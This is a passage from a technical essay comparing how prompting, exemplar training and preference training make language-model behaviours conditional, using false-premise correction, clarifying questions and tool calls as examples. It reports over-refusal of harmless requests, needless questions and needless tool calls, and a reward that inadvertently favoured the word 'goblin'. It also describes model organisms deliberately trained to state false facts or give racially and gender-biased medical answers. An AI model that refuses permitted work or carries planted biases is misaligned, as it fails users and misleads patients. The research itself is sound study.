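| Refusals and 248 matched examples | 8.0% | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% |

Surprisingly, a model with thousands of ordinary instructions in its training set refused nearly every school maths problem. This may be particular to the setup, since Qwen2.5 refused 30.4% after the same training. The look-alike column also needs some caution because OR-Bench's hard set contains harmful prompts. But the matched examples led both models to refuse fewer harmless requests on all five tests, with roughly a ninetieth as many examples.

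The controls have to match the original requests quite closely. When the researchers reworded the controls so that each could lose one detail of the original request, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. In the running example, this suggests the best control for a question about Arctic penguins is the same question about Antarctic ones. A thousand requests for recipes would do less to stop the model from objecting to sound questions about penguins. They might still help keep corrections out of recipes, much as ordinary web text weakened the traces in Minder and colleagues' models.

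There is no general answer to how many controls are enough. A sensible procedure is to start with one close control for each trigger example, measure the false-alarm rate on new look-alikes, and add controls of whichever type still causes false alarms.

### When the controls suppress the behaviour

Adding control examples can also lower the hit rate along with the false-alarm rate. This happens in the toy model if the trigger is invisible, so that t = 0 for every question. The model can't tell which examples call for an objection, so its loss is lowest when it objects at the same rate as the training data. If half the examples contain an objection, it will object to half of all questions. If added controls reduce that share to a tenth, it will object to only a tenth of questions, including those with false premises.

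Real models can usually detect the trigger to some extent, so the trade-off is less severe. Training on Gupta and colleagues' look-alikes raised the rate of harmful replies from the hardest-trained 8B model from 2.1% to 5.1%. In Xue and colleagues' work, training on close matches let through 8.0% of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% for general examples. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious each error is relative to the other. Three extra harmful replies in a hundred may be unacceptable in a safety system, but most developers would gladly let a model miss three more false premises in a hundred if it stopped contradicting people who were right.

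Long replies also count for more than short ones in training, because trainers commonly average the loss over all the tokens in a batch. Martin and Roger had 3,000 classification examples, each with a single-token answer, and 200,000 general examples averaging about 4,000 tokens. When they shuffled the two sets together, the classification training lost much of its effect. The effect largely remained when they trained on the classification examples first and the general ones afterwards, at least in the bigger models. Multiplying the classification loss by 125 also helped on the 8-billion-parameter model.

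A developer teaching false-premise correction could easily make the same mistake by writing one-sentence corrections but page-long plain answers for the controls. The controls would dominate the loss even if the two were equal in number, and the model might also learn to associate corrections with short replies. Keeping both kinds of reply about equally long is safer.

Developers can also reduce false alarms by changing the trigger examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the refusals in safety data into a refusal statement, such as an apology, and the reason for refusing. Training on the reasons alone led to fewer false refusals and rarely made the model less safe. Unlike a refusal statement, which can be the same every time, a reason has to fit the request. By the same logic, corrections that always open with "Actually, that's a misconception" may teach the model the opening more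 than the judgement of when to correct. Examples that state the fact directly, such as that no penguins live wild in the Arctic, might spread less to other prompts, though nobody seems to have tested this for false premises.

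## What preference and reward training produce

Preference and reward training can mark a reply as bad, whereas exemplar training can only show a model what to write. Developers can therefore directly discourage a model from objecting to sound questions. Whether its objections become responsive depends largely on whether developers do this.

### The DPO loss

Each training item for direct preference optimisation has a prompt x, a better reply y⁺ and a worse reply y⁻. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a loss that for one item comes to:

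loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(P(y⁺ | x) / R(y⁺ | x)) − log(P(y⁻ | x) / R(y⁻ | x))])

P is a reply's probability under the model in training. R is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO, which is usually the exemplar-trained model. P(y⁺ | x) / R(y⁺ | x) is therefore the factor by which the better reply's probability has changed since DPO began, and the other ratio is the same for the worse reply. The loss falls as the first ratio grows relative to the second. The smaller the number β is, the further apart the ratios have to move before the loss levels off, so a small β lets the model drift further from the reference.

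Suppose the reference model gives a correction a probability of 0.2 and an invented answer 0.1 (real replies have far smaller probabilities). At the start, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correction and halves that of the invented answer, the bracket becomes log 2 − log 0.5, or 1.39. With β at 1, the loss falls to 0.22, but with β at 0.1, it falls only to 0.63.

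Every training step pushes log P(y⁺ | x) up and log P(y⁻ | x) down, with a weight that starts at one half and shrinks as the log ratio of y⁺ rises relative to that of y⁻. In the example, the weight is down to 0.2 with β at 1 but only to 0.47 with β at 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make a model's output degenerate. The two pushes can interfere because they change the same parameters and the replies often share wording. Since the loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, it can fall even when both replies become less probable, as long as the probability of the worse reply falls by a larger factor.

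The loss comes from reward training, which usually maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The ideal solution is:

P(y | x) = R(y | x) × e^(reward / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β × log(P / R) + β × log Z(x). Z(x) would be very hard to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reply's reward from the other's, leaving the quantity inside the sigmoid.

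### What a pair adds to an example

The subtraction also removes much of what the two replies have in common. Suppose a user asks which novel Newton published in 1687. The better reply might be "In 1687 Newton published the *Principia*, which isn't a novel", and the worse one "In 1687 Newton published a romance set in Venice". The words "In 1687 Newton published" have the same probability in both replies, because the same text comes before them, so they cancel exactly. Exemplar training on the better reply would make that opening more likely. After the opening, the preceding text differs, so a shared tone or length cancels only roughly. DPO should still concentrate on the difference between the replies, which here is mainly the correction.

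However, the model can also learn any other feature that tends to accompany the preferred replies. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a Llama model on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, DPO increased its use of formatting such as bold type, tables and emojis. If the preferred corrections in a dataset are usually longer than the rejected inventions, the model can learn to write longer replies to all prompts.

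A preference pair can also mark the behaviour as worse on a control case, such as the question about Gates's software, and this has a strong effect from the start of training. In exemplar training, a control example pushes against objections only in proportion to how often the model already makes them, which is why the toy model's false-alarm rate rose before it fell. DPO gives the pair a weight of one half at the start, however rare the objection is.

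Neither advantage makes the behaviour conditional if every preference pair comes from a trigger case. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so training never contrasts a false premise with a true one. The objection is always the preferred reply, so a model that always objects can reach as low a loss as one that objects only to false premises. In the toy model, b and w would again rise together.

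Adding ordinary pairs doesn't help much either. In exemplar training, an ordinary reply with no objection makes objections a little less likely. In DPO, if neither reply objects, this effect largely cancels because the replies share the absence of an objection. This may partly explain why planted traits spread so easily in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments. They rewrote the replies to 5% of the exemplar prompts to show a trait. For 5% of the preference prompts, they wrote a better reply with the trait and a worse, neutral one. When the trait was a fondness for goblins, the trained model discussed goblins in half of its replies to a set of benchmark tasks.

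### The creature words

They probably borrowed the goblin trait from OpenAI, whose models had acquired it by accident. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

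Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and the company found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so it averaged nearly 80 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy system prompt's instruction to use playful language explains some of this, but not why mentions of goblins increased from one model to the next. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality's playfulness scored the outputs with those words higher, so in practice it also rewarded particular words.

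Developers had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of the words rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. In the ideal solution above, a reward on one set of prompts leaves the replies to all other prompts unchanged, because the formula for each prompt contains only that prompt's rewards. In an actual model, the same weights produce the replies to every prompt, so training on some prompts can change the replies to others.

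Two rates can grow by the same factor and still be very different. OpenAI hasn't published the rates, but suppose that 2% of Nerdy responses and 0.025% of other responses mentioned goblins before training, and that both figures then quadrupled, to 8% and 0.1%. The behaviour would still be far more common under the Nerdy prompt. Hit rate minus false-alarm rate would have risen from about 2 points to 8, which would look like a gain in selectivity even though the model had learned nothing about when to mention goblins. When rates are low, adding the same amount to the toy model's b on every prompt multiplies all the rates by about the same factor. We would therefore expect the pattern OpenAI found if training had made the model more likely to mention goblins in general, and the difference between the two conditions still came from the prompt, as it had before training.

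By the definitions used here, the change isn't purely responsive, because the rate without the prompt rose well above its starting level. Without absolute rates, we can't say whether the behaviour became habitual. The increase was at least large enough for people to notice, since 97.5% of responses came from outside the Nerdy personality.

Developers often reuse a model's outputs as training data, and OpenAI thinks this made the problem worse. Rewarded outputs contained the creature words, so the model produced more of them, and some of those outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning. The next round of training then taught the model to use the words by imitation, even without the Nerdy prompt. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs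 were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4's traffic dropped when the personality was retired, but that alone doesn't show that the model had changed, since most of the goblin mentions had come from Nerdy responses. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added the Codex instruction described earlier.

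OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it rests on audits and on rates tracked during training. The company doesn't report training the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would show how much of the growth the reward caused.

### Conditional lessons in a preference dataset

Developers can look for such problems before training. Bhalla and colleagues compared the better and worse replies in Dolci using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. For each type of prompt, they measured how much more a feature appeared in the better replies than in the worse ones, then subtracted the same difference for all other prompts. An overall average could show that better replies contain more refusals, but not whether the dataset could be teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests or requests for ordinary advice.

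This method suggested four unwanted behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt:

- flattering users who propose speculative physics
- writing fan fiction with questionable content
- recognising which benchmark a question comes from
- adding web links, nearly always invented, to replies on sensitive subjects

All four were more common after DPO than in the exemplar-trained model. Preference training can therefore unintentionally strengthen behaviour in narrow circumstances. The types of prompt involved often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

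The physics case looks the most clearly conditional. On general tests of sycophancy, the exemplar-trained model already scored high, and DPO changed its score only slightly. The other three cases lack this comparison. For example, the researchers counted links only in replies about sensitive subjects, so we don't know whether links also became more common elsewhere.

The researchers tried several ways of stopping DPO from teaching the four behaviours. The best one reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. DPO still increased the fan-fiction behaviour after the fan-fiction examples were filtered out. One likely reason is that the exemplar data contained a much larger set of similar stories, so other preference pairs may have strengthened a tendency the model already had.

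Refusals changed in a more habitual way. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, DPO on Dolci made refusals of harmful requests less common, but it also reduced refusals of harmless requests and of look-alikes from XSTest. The models had mostly become less ready to refuse anything. A technique called reward shaping did better. It adds or subtracts a multiple of a feature's score from the reward:

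new reward = old reward − λ × (score for the feature)

A positive λ discourages the feature and a negative one encourages it. Only this method fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

The same technique can amplify a personality trait. When the researchers encouraged playfulness on every training example, the model became steadily more playful as they increased the bonus, while its benchmark scores fell roughly in proportion. They also amplified a poetic tone, but only for creative writing. A developer can restrict a bonus this way with a mask, which multiplies it by 1 for prompts on the chosen topic and by 0 for all others. But the Nerdy reward also applied to only one kind of prompt, and a mask of 0 doesn't discourage poetic replies to maths questions, so a tester would still need to check those questions. Setting the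 mask to −1 for maths questions would discourage poetic replies there.

### Rewarding questions that help

Clarifying questions are harder to reward correctly, because a question is worth asking only if the answer is useful. A grader given only a single reply tends to undervalue them. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into tokens. One reply supplies code that also removes common words, which the user didn't want. The other is a question about the user's preferences. A helpfulness grader scored the code higher, and a grader that checked for a correct solution gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no solution.

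Wu and colleagues' system, CollabLLM, scores a reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation, with another language model playing a user who has a goal in mind. The reward combines task success, a penalty for length and a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was. In the example, this reward strongly favoured the question.

One version of the model was trained by DPO on coding conversations, with simulated conversations used to decide which replies were better. It was then tested on questions about short passages from Abg-CoQA, which it had never seen. The table's rates of asking for clarification are converted from the published accuracies, and the d-primes are calculated from those rates.

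| Model on Abg-CoQA | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (starting model) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.32 |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 0.69 |

CollabLLM asks for clarification on about half of ambiguous questions, but also on more than a quarter of clear ones. Training doubled its d-prime, which measures how well it tells the two kinds of question apart, but GPT-4o does about as well while asking far less often. Most of the change was in the criterion, which fell by about 0.9, meaning the model became more inclined to ask in general. A purely responsive change with the same gain in d-prime would have lowered the criterion by less than 0.2. The interactivity rating may be partly responsible, since needless questions can also make a conversation more interactive.

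People may not mind some extra questions. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, those using CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those using the starting model, though one participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) built the condition into the reward more directly. Their system, CIGAsk, described in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, combines three rewards. One scores the final answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shares with the correct answer.

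Another reward depends on how much information a question obtains. Suppose a financial table lists a figure for both 2018 and 2019, and the user hasn't said which year they want. The model asks, and a simulated user says 2019. A frozen copy of the model then estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. If the reply raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or 1.39, and the reward is 0.3 times that. "Could you provide more context?" would probably get almost no reward, because the user would repeat the request.

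The remaining reward depends on whether each training question is labelled ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear question directly scores zero.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, and tested it on new questions from the same set. They also trained versions without some of the rewards.

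| Rewards used in training | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | d-prime | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.45 | 0.683 |
| Answer and information | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.85 | 0.736 |
| Answer and ambiguity labels | 76.3% | 16.7% | 1.68 | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 1.78 | 0.795 |

The labels account for most of the model's improvement in deciding when to ask questions. The information reward mainly improved what it asked, as the answer scores show. Without the labels, the model asked few needless questions but failed to ask in more than four in five ambiguous cases, because a conversation without a question earns no information reward but incurs no penalty.

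Even the full version is less selective in practice than one would expect from its d-prime. About 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so at these rates only about 39% of the model's clarifying questions would be warranted. The same rewards worked much better on Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones, so about 83% of its clarifying questions would be warranted. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference between models could be chance.

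Before reward training, the Qwen model had learned from about 1,300 example conversations with clarifying questions, and its system prompt told it to clarify if a question was ambiguous, but it never asked a clarifying question in testing. Reward training samples replies more randomly than the test did, so the model could presumably still produce occasional clarifying questions to be rewarded. If it had never asked under any conditions, reward training could not have strengthened the behaviour.

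The finished Qwen model asked for clarification on 5.6% of questions in TriviaQA and 9.4% in NQ Open, two general question sets that weren't part of its training. Li and colleagues take these low rates as a sign of restraint, but neither test separates ambiguous questions from clear ones. In AmbigNQ, which was made from the same source as NQ Open, 79% of questions are labelled ambiguous. If NQ Open has a similar share, the model failed to ask for clarification on most of its ambiguous questions.

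In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured needless questions separately. They took 250 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each, one that hid what the user wanted done and another that also removed most of the details. Their training method, DialogGRPO, scores each candidate question by how many missing details it obtains and how good the eventual answer is. After this training, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters asked questions in response to 91.2% of the vaguest requests, up from 2.0%, but only 5.2% of the complete ones, up from 1.6%, which gives a d-prime of almost 3. The released version of CollabLLM asked questions in response to only 4.4% of the vaguest requests. Zhang, Bao and colleagues attribute this to CollabLLM's focus on specific tasks such as document editing, coding and mathematics.

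Zhang, Bao and colleagues say DialogGRPO rarely asks needless questions because it scores candidate questions against one another, which gives useless ones low scores. The formula doesn't quite support this. If all the candidates are equally useless, none scores below the average, and training still makes each of them a little more likely. A version that used exemplar training on the best-scoring conversations also asked needless questions on only 6.4% of complete requests. The low rate may therefore come from the conversations themselves, which end once the model has enough information and so include examples of when to stop as well as when to ask.

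Transfer was weaker here too. On AmbigQA, a Gemma model trained the same way asked for clarification on 34.4% of the ambiguous questions. Its published scores imply that about 64% of the questions it asked about were ambiguous. In Su and Cardie's sample of the same dataset, 57.5% of questions were ambiguous, so a model that asked at random would have done nearly as well.

### Paying for restraint

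In the more successful cases, the model's reward for asking a question depended on whether the question was useful for that request. CIGAsk's labels gave the same action a reward of 0.3 in one case and a penalty of 0.3 in another. The Nerdy reward, by contrast, tended to favour mentioning a goblin whether or not it improved the reply.

The sizes of these rewards and penalties determine how readily the model should ask for clarification. Suppose the model estimates that a question has a probability q of being ambiguous. Under the label reward alone, the expected reward is 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) for asking and −0.3q for answering directly, so asking is better whenever q is above one third. If the model also received 0.3 for correctly answering a clear question directly, the threshold would be one half. The lower threshold may help explain why the Qwen model asked about so many clear questions.

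The same calculation works for any behaviour. Let A be how much more a hit earns than a miss, and B how much more correct restraint earns than a false alarm. The behaviour pays when:

q > B / (A + B)

If B, the penalty for needless objections, is zero, objecting always raises the expected reward, so training produces the crude model from the start of the running example. A developer who wants the model to object only when a premise is at least 80% likely to be false would set B to four times A, the reward for correcting a false premise.

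The training prompts matter as much as the rewards and penalties. If they contain no sound questions, the penalty for objecting to one never applies, however large it is. If half of them contain a false premise, training fits the model to a much higher rate than in real use, where perhaps 2% of prompts contain one. Evidence that makes a premise 80% likely to be false in training would make it only about 8% likely to be false in real use. Developers can correct for this by training on a more realistic mix of prompts or by making B much larger.

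## The three methods compared on the same cases

Most of the results so far come from separate studies, each with its own models, triggers and control cases, so we can't simply compare rates across methods. A direct comparison would give one model the same behaviour by prompting, by exemplar training and by preference training, then test every version on the same prompts.

### One behaviour installed three ways

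The closest study to that experiment had a different aim. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools for reading a model's internals work equally well however the model acquired its behaviour. It used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give an odd or unwanted behaviour in order to study it. The researchers gave two small models, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, three behaviours: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

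Some versions had only an instruction in the prompt. Others were trained on sample conversations (exemplar training) or with DPO. Another group was trained on invented documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that included the behaviour without showing a conversation. Each version answered 435 trigger cases and 1,000 control cases. The controls came from a general chat dataset, excluding any prompts that touched on the trigger's subject.

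The researchers adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the amount of data until the trained versions had similar hit rates. OLMo mentioned submarines in 20.7% of its replies to military prompts before training, 75.2% after exemplar training and 74.9% after DPO. Its false-alarm rate was 0.4% after exemplar training and 0.0% after DPO. The prompted models had much higher false-alarm rates, up to 12.5%, even though the researchers had revised the prompts to reduce them.

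By the definitions used here, both kinds of training produced responsive behaviour, but DPO led to fewer false alarms. Across all three behaviours and both models, the 12 versions trained on sample conversations produced 22 false alarms in 12,000 replies, and the 12 versions that had DPO added to a finished model produced 7. The difference is probably not due to chance, but it amounts to about one reply in a thousand.

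The toy model predicts few false alarms when the trigger is easy to recognise, and a military subject is about as easy to recognise as a trigger can be. This may explain why these rates stayed near zero even in the half of the versions that had no unrelated examples in their training data, although training on trigger cases alone produced many false alarms in the toy model. Submarines would also be hard to work into a reply about a spreadsheet, whereas objecting to a premise fits almost anywhere and so could spread more easily.

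The control prompts were also easy to tell apart from the trigger prompts, because the researchers had removed every prompt near the trigger's subject, including look-alikes such as questions about research submersibles or wartime poetry. We therefore don't know whether the models had learned to respond to military subjects or to something broader.

The prompting result needs even more caution. Hit rates were matched only for the trained versions, so a prompted model may have shown the behaviour more strongly everywhere. Models with a billion parameters are also poor at following conditions, and Yoon and colleagues' test of stored preferences suggests that larger ones can do much better.

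A prompted model's false alarms can carry over to models trained on its replies. Szablewski and colleagues also trained fresh models to imitate the replies of the prompted and trained models, as developers often do to make a prompted behaviour last. False-alarm rates were at most 1.3% for imitators of trained models and 3.2% for imitators of prompted ones. The 3.2% rate came from an OLMo model that had learned to mention submarines from a prompted Gemma. Imitators of the DPO-trained Gemmas never mentioned submarines on the controls. Developers who use a prompt to generate training examples should probably check them first for needless uses of the behaviour.

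### What a fair comparison holds fixed

All the versions should begin from the same starting model. This can be difficult because preference training usually follows exemplar training. Comparing an exemplar-trained model with one that had exemplar training and then DPO measures the value of adding DPO, not whether DPO is better than exemplar training. Szablewski and colleagues avoided this problem by adding each method separately to the same finished model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which studies whether trained models still adapt to their context, applied reward training to Llama 3.1 and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini. Each method can be compared with exemplar training on the same model, but a difference between DPO and reward training could be due to the difference between Llama and GPT.

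The training prompts and good replies should also match. Researchers can make exemplar data from preference pairs by dropping the worse reply from each, as Szablewski and colleagues did wherever they had preference data. The DPO data then differs only in including the worse replies.

Control examples matter most, given how much they changed the results of exemplar training. If only the preference data includes sound questions with plain answers, a lower false-alarm rate is weak evidence about the effect of DPO. The DPO runs in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* used 438 pairs per pass through the data, and the preferred answer took the same side of the question in every pair. The researchers presented each question with its two answers in both orders so the model couldn't learn to pick whichever came first, but no pair showed a situation in which the other answer would be better.

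The methods should be compared at equal hit rates, because applying any method more strongly tends to raise both its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. Suppose two methods each produce a d-prime of 2, but one has a hit rate of 95% and the other 80%. Their false-alarm rates will be about 36% and 12%. The first method looks three times as habitual, although a shorter training run might have given it the same rates as the second.

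Researchers can match hit rates by saving copies of the model during training and choosing among them on a separate set of prompts. Another option is to average the weights of the trained model and the starting model:

new weights = (1 − q) × starting weights + q × trained weights

The formula gives the trained model at q = 1 and the starting model at q = 0. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used it to undo some of the side effects of training. In one of their models, lowering q reduced the hit rate unevenly. The rate hardly changed until q fell below 0.8, and it dropped under the level they required only at 0.6 or less.

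Each method should get the same amount of tuning, and the final comparison should use prompts that were not used for tuning. Identical settings would be unfair, since Wang and colleagues found that exemplar training needed learning rates roughly ten times as high as DPO did.

### Biased doctors

Wang and colleagues met more of these conditions than most. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions: aggressive treatment for young patients, low doses for Asian patients, and a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. Both methods used 1,500 trigger cases and 500 control cases for each bias. In the control cases, the patient belonged to another group and the right answer was the ordinary medical one. The trigger and control cases are close to minimal pairs, and the controls are much harder than Szablewski and colleagues' controls.

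A training run passed if it met the thresholds for both rates. For age and race, the model had to choose the biased answer in at least 60% of trigger cases and at most 30% of controls. For gender, the limits were 75% and 5%. The 30% limit is stricter than it looks because the biased answer was also the correct one in roughly a quarter of the age controls and a third of the race controls.

DPO passed more often than exemplar training for race (14 of 18 runs, compared with 7) and gender (12 compared with 8). For age, exemplar training passed in 9 of 36 runs and DPO in 8. The runs that passed after DPO kept 88% to 99% of the starting model's accuracy on general medical questions, compared with 74% to 89% after exemplar training.

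However, this DPO included substantial exemplar training. The researchers added the imitation loss on the better reply, weighted by one half, to the DPO loss because DPO alone mostly failed. On the age cases, pure DPO gave an average hit rate of 17.3%, below the starting model's 29.6%, and 43% of the replies contained no readable answer. This is the weakness described earlier, that the DPO loss can fall while both replies become less probable. Adding the imitation loss raised the hit rate to 62.7%. The result therefore favours a mixture of the two methods over exemplar training alone.

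Even the mixture had some spillover. In the same age runs, its false-alarm rate averaged 33.7%, up from the starting model's 22.8%. The pass counts are also rough, because each rate comes from 50 test cases. If the measured hit rate is 60%, the true rate could easily be 46% or 72%.

### When to call a tool

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) introduced the test that Dong and colleagues later used to study models' readiness to call software tools. The trigger is a request that an available tool can handle and that includes all the details the tool needs. Most of the controls are good look-alikes. In some, the researchers removed one required detail from a request, so the model should ask for it. In others, the user wants something related that the tool can't do, such as a student's grades when the tool only retrieves student records.

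The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on existing tool-calling examples, then made two improved versions. For one, they added the new test's training questions to the exemplar data. For the other, they trained the first model further with a form of preference training similar to DPO. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Model in *When2Call* | Calls the tool when it should | Calls the tool when it shouldn't | d-prime | Criterion (c) |
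|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing examples only | 97.4% | 54.1% | 1.84 | −1.02 |
| New questions in the exemplar data | 88.3% | 24.0% | 1.89 | −0.24 |
| Preference training on new questions | 76.6% | 15.5% | 1.74 | 0.14 |

Both new versions make far fewer needless calls, but their d-primes are almost the same as before. On these cases, training made the model less likely to call tools without clearly improving its ability to tell when a call was needed. Preference training produced the lowest false-alarm rate but also the lowest hit rate.

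The trained models did, however, learn what to do instead of calling a tool. In the 1,295 cases where the tool could not handle the request, the original model chose the reply admitting this 218 times, the exemplar-trained model 520 times and the preference-trained model 850 times. This accounts for most of the gain in overall accuracy, which rose from 49% to 68% with exemplar training and 70% with preference training.

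The results differ on easier controls. In an older test, where the tools on offer often have nothing to do with the request, the original model called one needlessly in 64% of cases, the exemplar-trained model in 39% and the preference-trained model in 22%. On requests that did need a tool, the share of correct calls was 62%, 58% and 63%. Preference training looks clearly better on this test, since it removed most of the needless calls without lowering the share of correct calls. But some of its training pairs contrasted a correct call with one that had wrong or missing details. Because a call counts as correct only if its details are right, the model may have made fewer calls when a tool was needed but got the details right more often, which would hide the drop in calls.

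The amounts of data also differed. Exemplar training used 6,000 new questions, and preference training used 10,500. In these tests, the models chose among four prepared replies. When they wrote their own, the preference-trained model had a larger lead in overall score, 66 to 57 on a scale of 100.

Exemplar training doesn't always make a model more reluctant. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer directly when it could manage without a tool and to call one when it couldn't. The model averaged 0.941 calls per task before training, 0.951 after 900 examples and 0.998 after 6,000. A separate method, which used a small trained probe to decide whether to call a tool, cut the average to 0.582 while accuracy fell by less than a point, so many of the calls must have been unnecessary. The averages don't show whether exemplar training shifted some calls to the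 tasks that needed them, although the trained model's accuracy did rise slightly.

### A chess model with a different kind of pair

The clearest gain in selectivity is in *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), which describes a chess program that follows written requests about style, such as "trade queens as early as possible". The request is the trigger, and a game under a different request is the control. After exemplar training, the program traded queens early in 53% of games when asked to and in 23% under a different request. Adding DPO changed these rates to 66% and 14% (the abstract rounds the first to 67%). D-prime rose from 0.81 to 1.49, while the criterion stayed at 0.33. The program therefore became better at trading queens early on request without becoming more inclined to do so in general. Its playing strength without a request did not change.

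The design of the pairs may explain this. Badanin kept the reply the same and changed the prompt, instead of pairing two replies to one prompt. Each pair has the same sequence of moves from a real game, once after a description that fits it and once after a description that doesn't. Training raises the probability of the moves after the right description relative to their probability after the wrong one.

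The toy model shows what this does. Take an objection that follows a false premise as the better item, and the same objection after a true premise as the worse one. Call the probabilities of objecting p₁ and p₀. The quantity that training pushes up is log p₁ − log p₀. Its slope with respect to b, the general readiness to object, is

(1 − p₁) − (1 − p₀) = p₀ − p₁

The slope for b is zero at the start, when the model objects equally often to both kinds of premise, and negative once the rates separate. The slope for w, the effect of the trigger, is 1 − p₁, which is always positive. The reverse pair has the same plain answer in both items, after a true premise in the better item and a false one in the worse. Its slope for b is p₁ − p₀. If the two pairs carry equal weight, their effects on b cancel and training changes only w, which is not the case with ordinary trigger-only pairs.

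In the derivation of DPO, Z(x) cancels because both replies share a prompt. Here the prompts differ, so the loss no longer corresponds exactly to maximising a reward, though training on it still teaches the model the contrast. It is also unclear how well the method would transfer from chess moves to conversation. A developer could test it on false premises by pairing the same correction with both the Arctic and Antarctic questions.

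Like Ross and colleagues' comparison, Badanin's measures the effect of adding a stage, and the two stages used different data. Exemplar training covered about 27 million sides of games (one player's moves in one game), each with five descriptions that fitted it. DPO used about half a million of these sides and added mismatched descriptions. Exemplar training had nothing equivalent, so some of the gain may come from the contrast between fitting and mismatched descriptions rather than from the DPO loss itself.

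### The rates side by side

Each cell below gives the hit rate, then the false-alarm rate, except where it gives the number of runs that passed both thresholds. The rows for Szablewski and colleagues show OLMo without unrelated training data. Prompting has no column because only their study included it; its false-alarm rates reached 12.5%.

| Behaviour | Starting model | Exemplar training | Preference training | Did the training data differ? |
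|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines (Szablewski and colleagues) | 20.7% / 0.0% | 75.2% / 0.4% | 74.9% / 0.0% | In amount, to match hit rates |
| Italian dishes (same study) | 3.0% / 0.1% | 11.3% / 0.2% | 14.5% / 0.0% | In amount, to match hit rates |
| False baking facts (same study) | 3.2% / 0.0% | 30.6% / 0.1% | 28.5% / 0.1% | In amount, to match hit rates |
| Age bias (Wang and colleagues) | 29.6% / 22.8% | 9 of 36 runs passed | 8 of 36 runs passed | No, but DPO included an imitation term |
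| Race bias (same study) | 25.6% / 24.4% | 7 of 18 runs passed | 14 of 18 runs passed | No, but DPO included an imitation term |
| Gender bias (same study) | 4.4% / 2.4% | 8 of 18 runs passed | 12 of 18 runs passed | No, but DPO included an imitation term |
| Tool calls (Ross and colleagues) | 97.4% / 54.1% | 88.3% / 24.0% | 76.6% / 15.5% | **Yes**, in amount and content |
| Early queen trades (Badanin) | Not applicable | 53% / 23% | 66% / 14%, after exemplar training | **Yes**, mismatched descriptions only in DPO |

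### Tests of strength and persistence

Many comparisons of these methods have no control cases. They measure how strongly a trait appears, or how well it survives attempts to remove it.

*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) compared five ways of giving a model a personality, described by scores for traits such as extraversion. Two copies of a model with different scores held a conversation, and judges picked the copy that showed more of a given trait. Guessing would be right half the time. Judges also rated how natural the conversation sounded, from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

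| Method | Right copy picked by language models | Naturalness, rated by language models | Right copy picked by people | Naturalness, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
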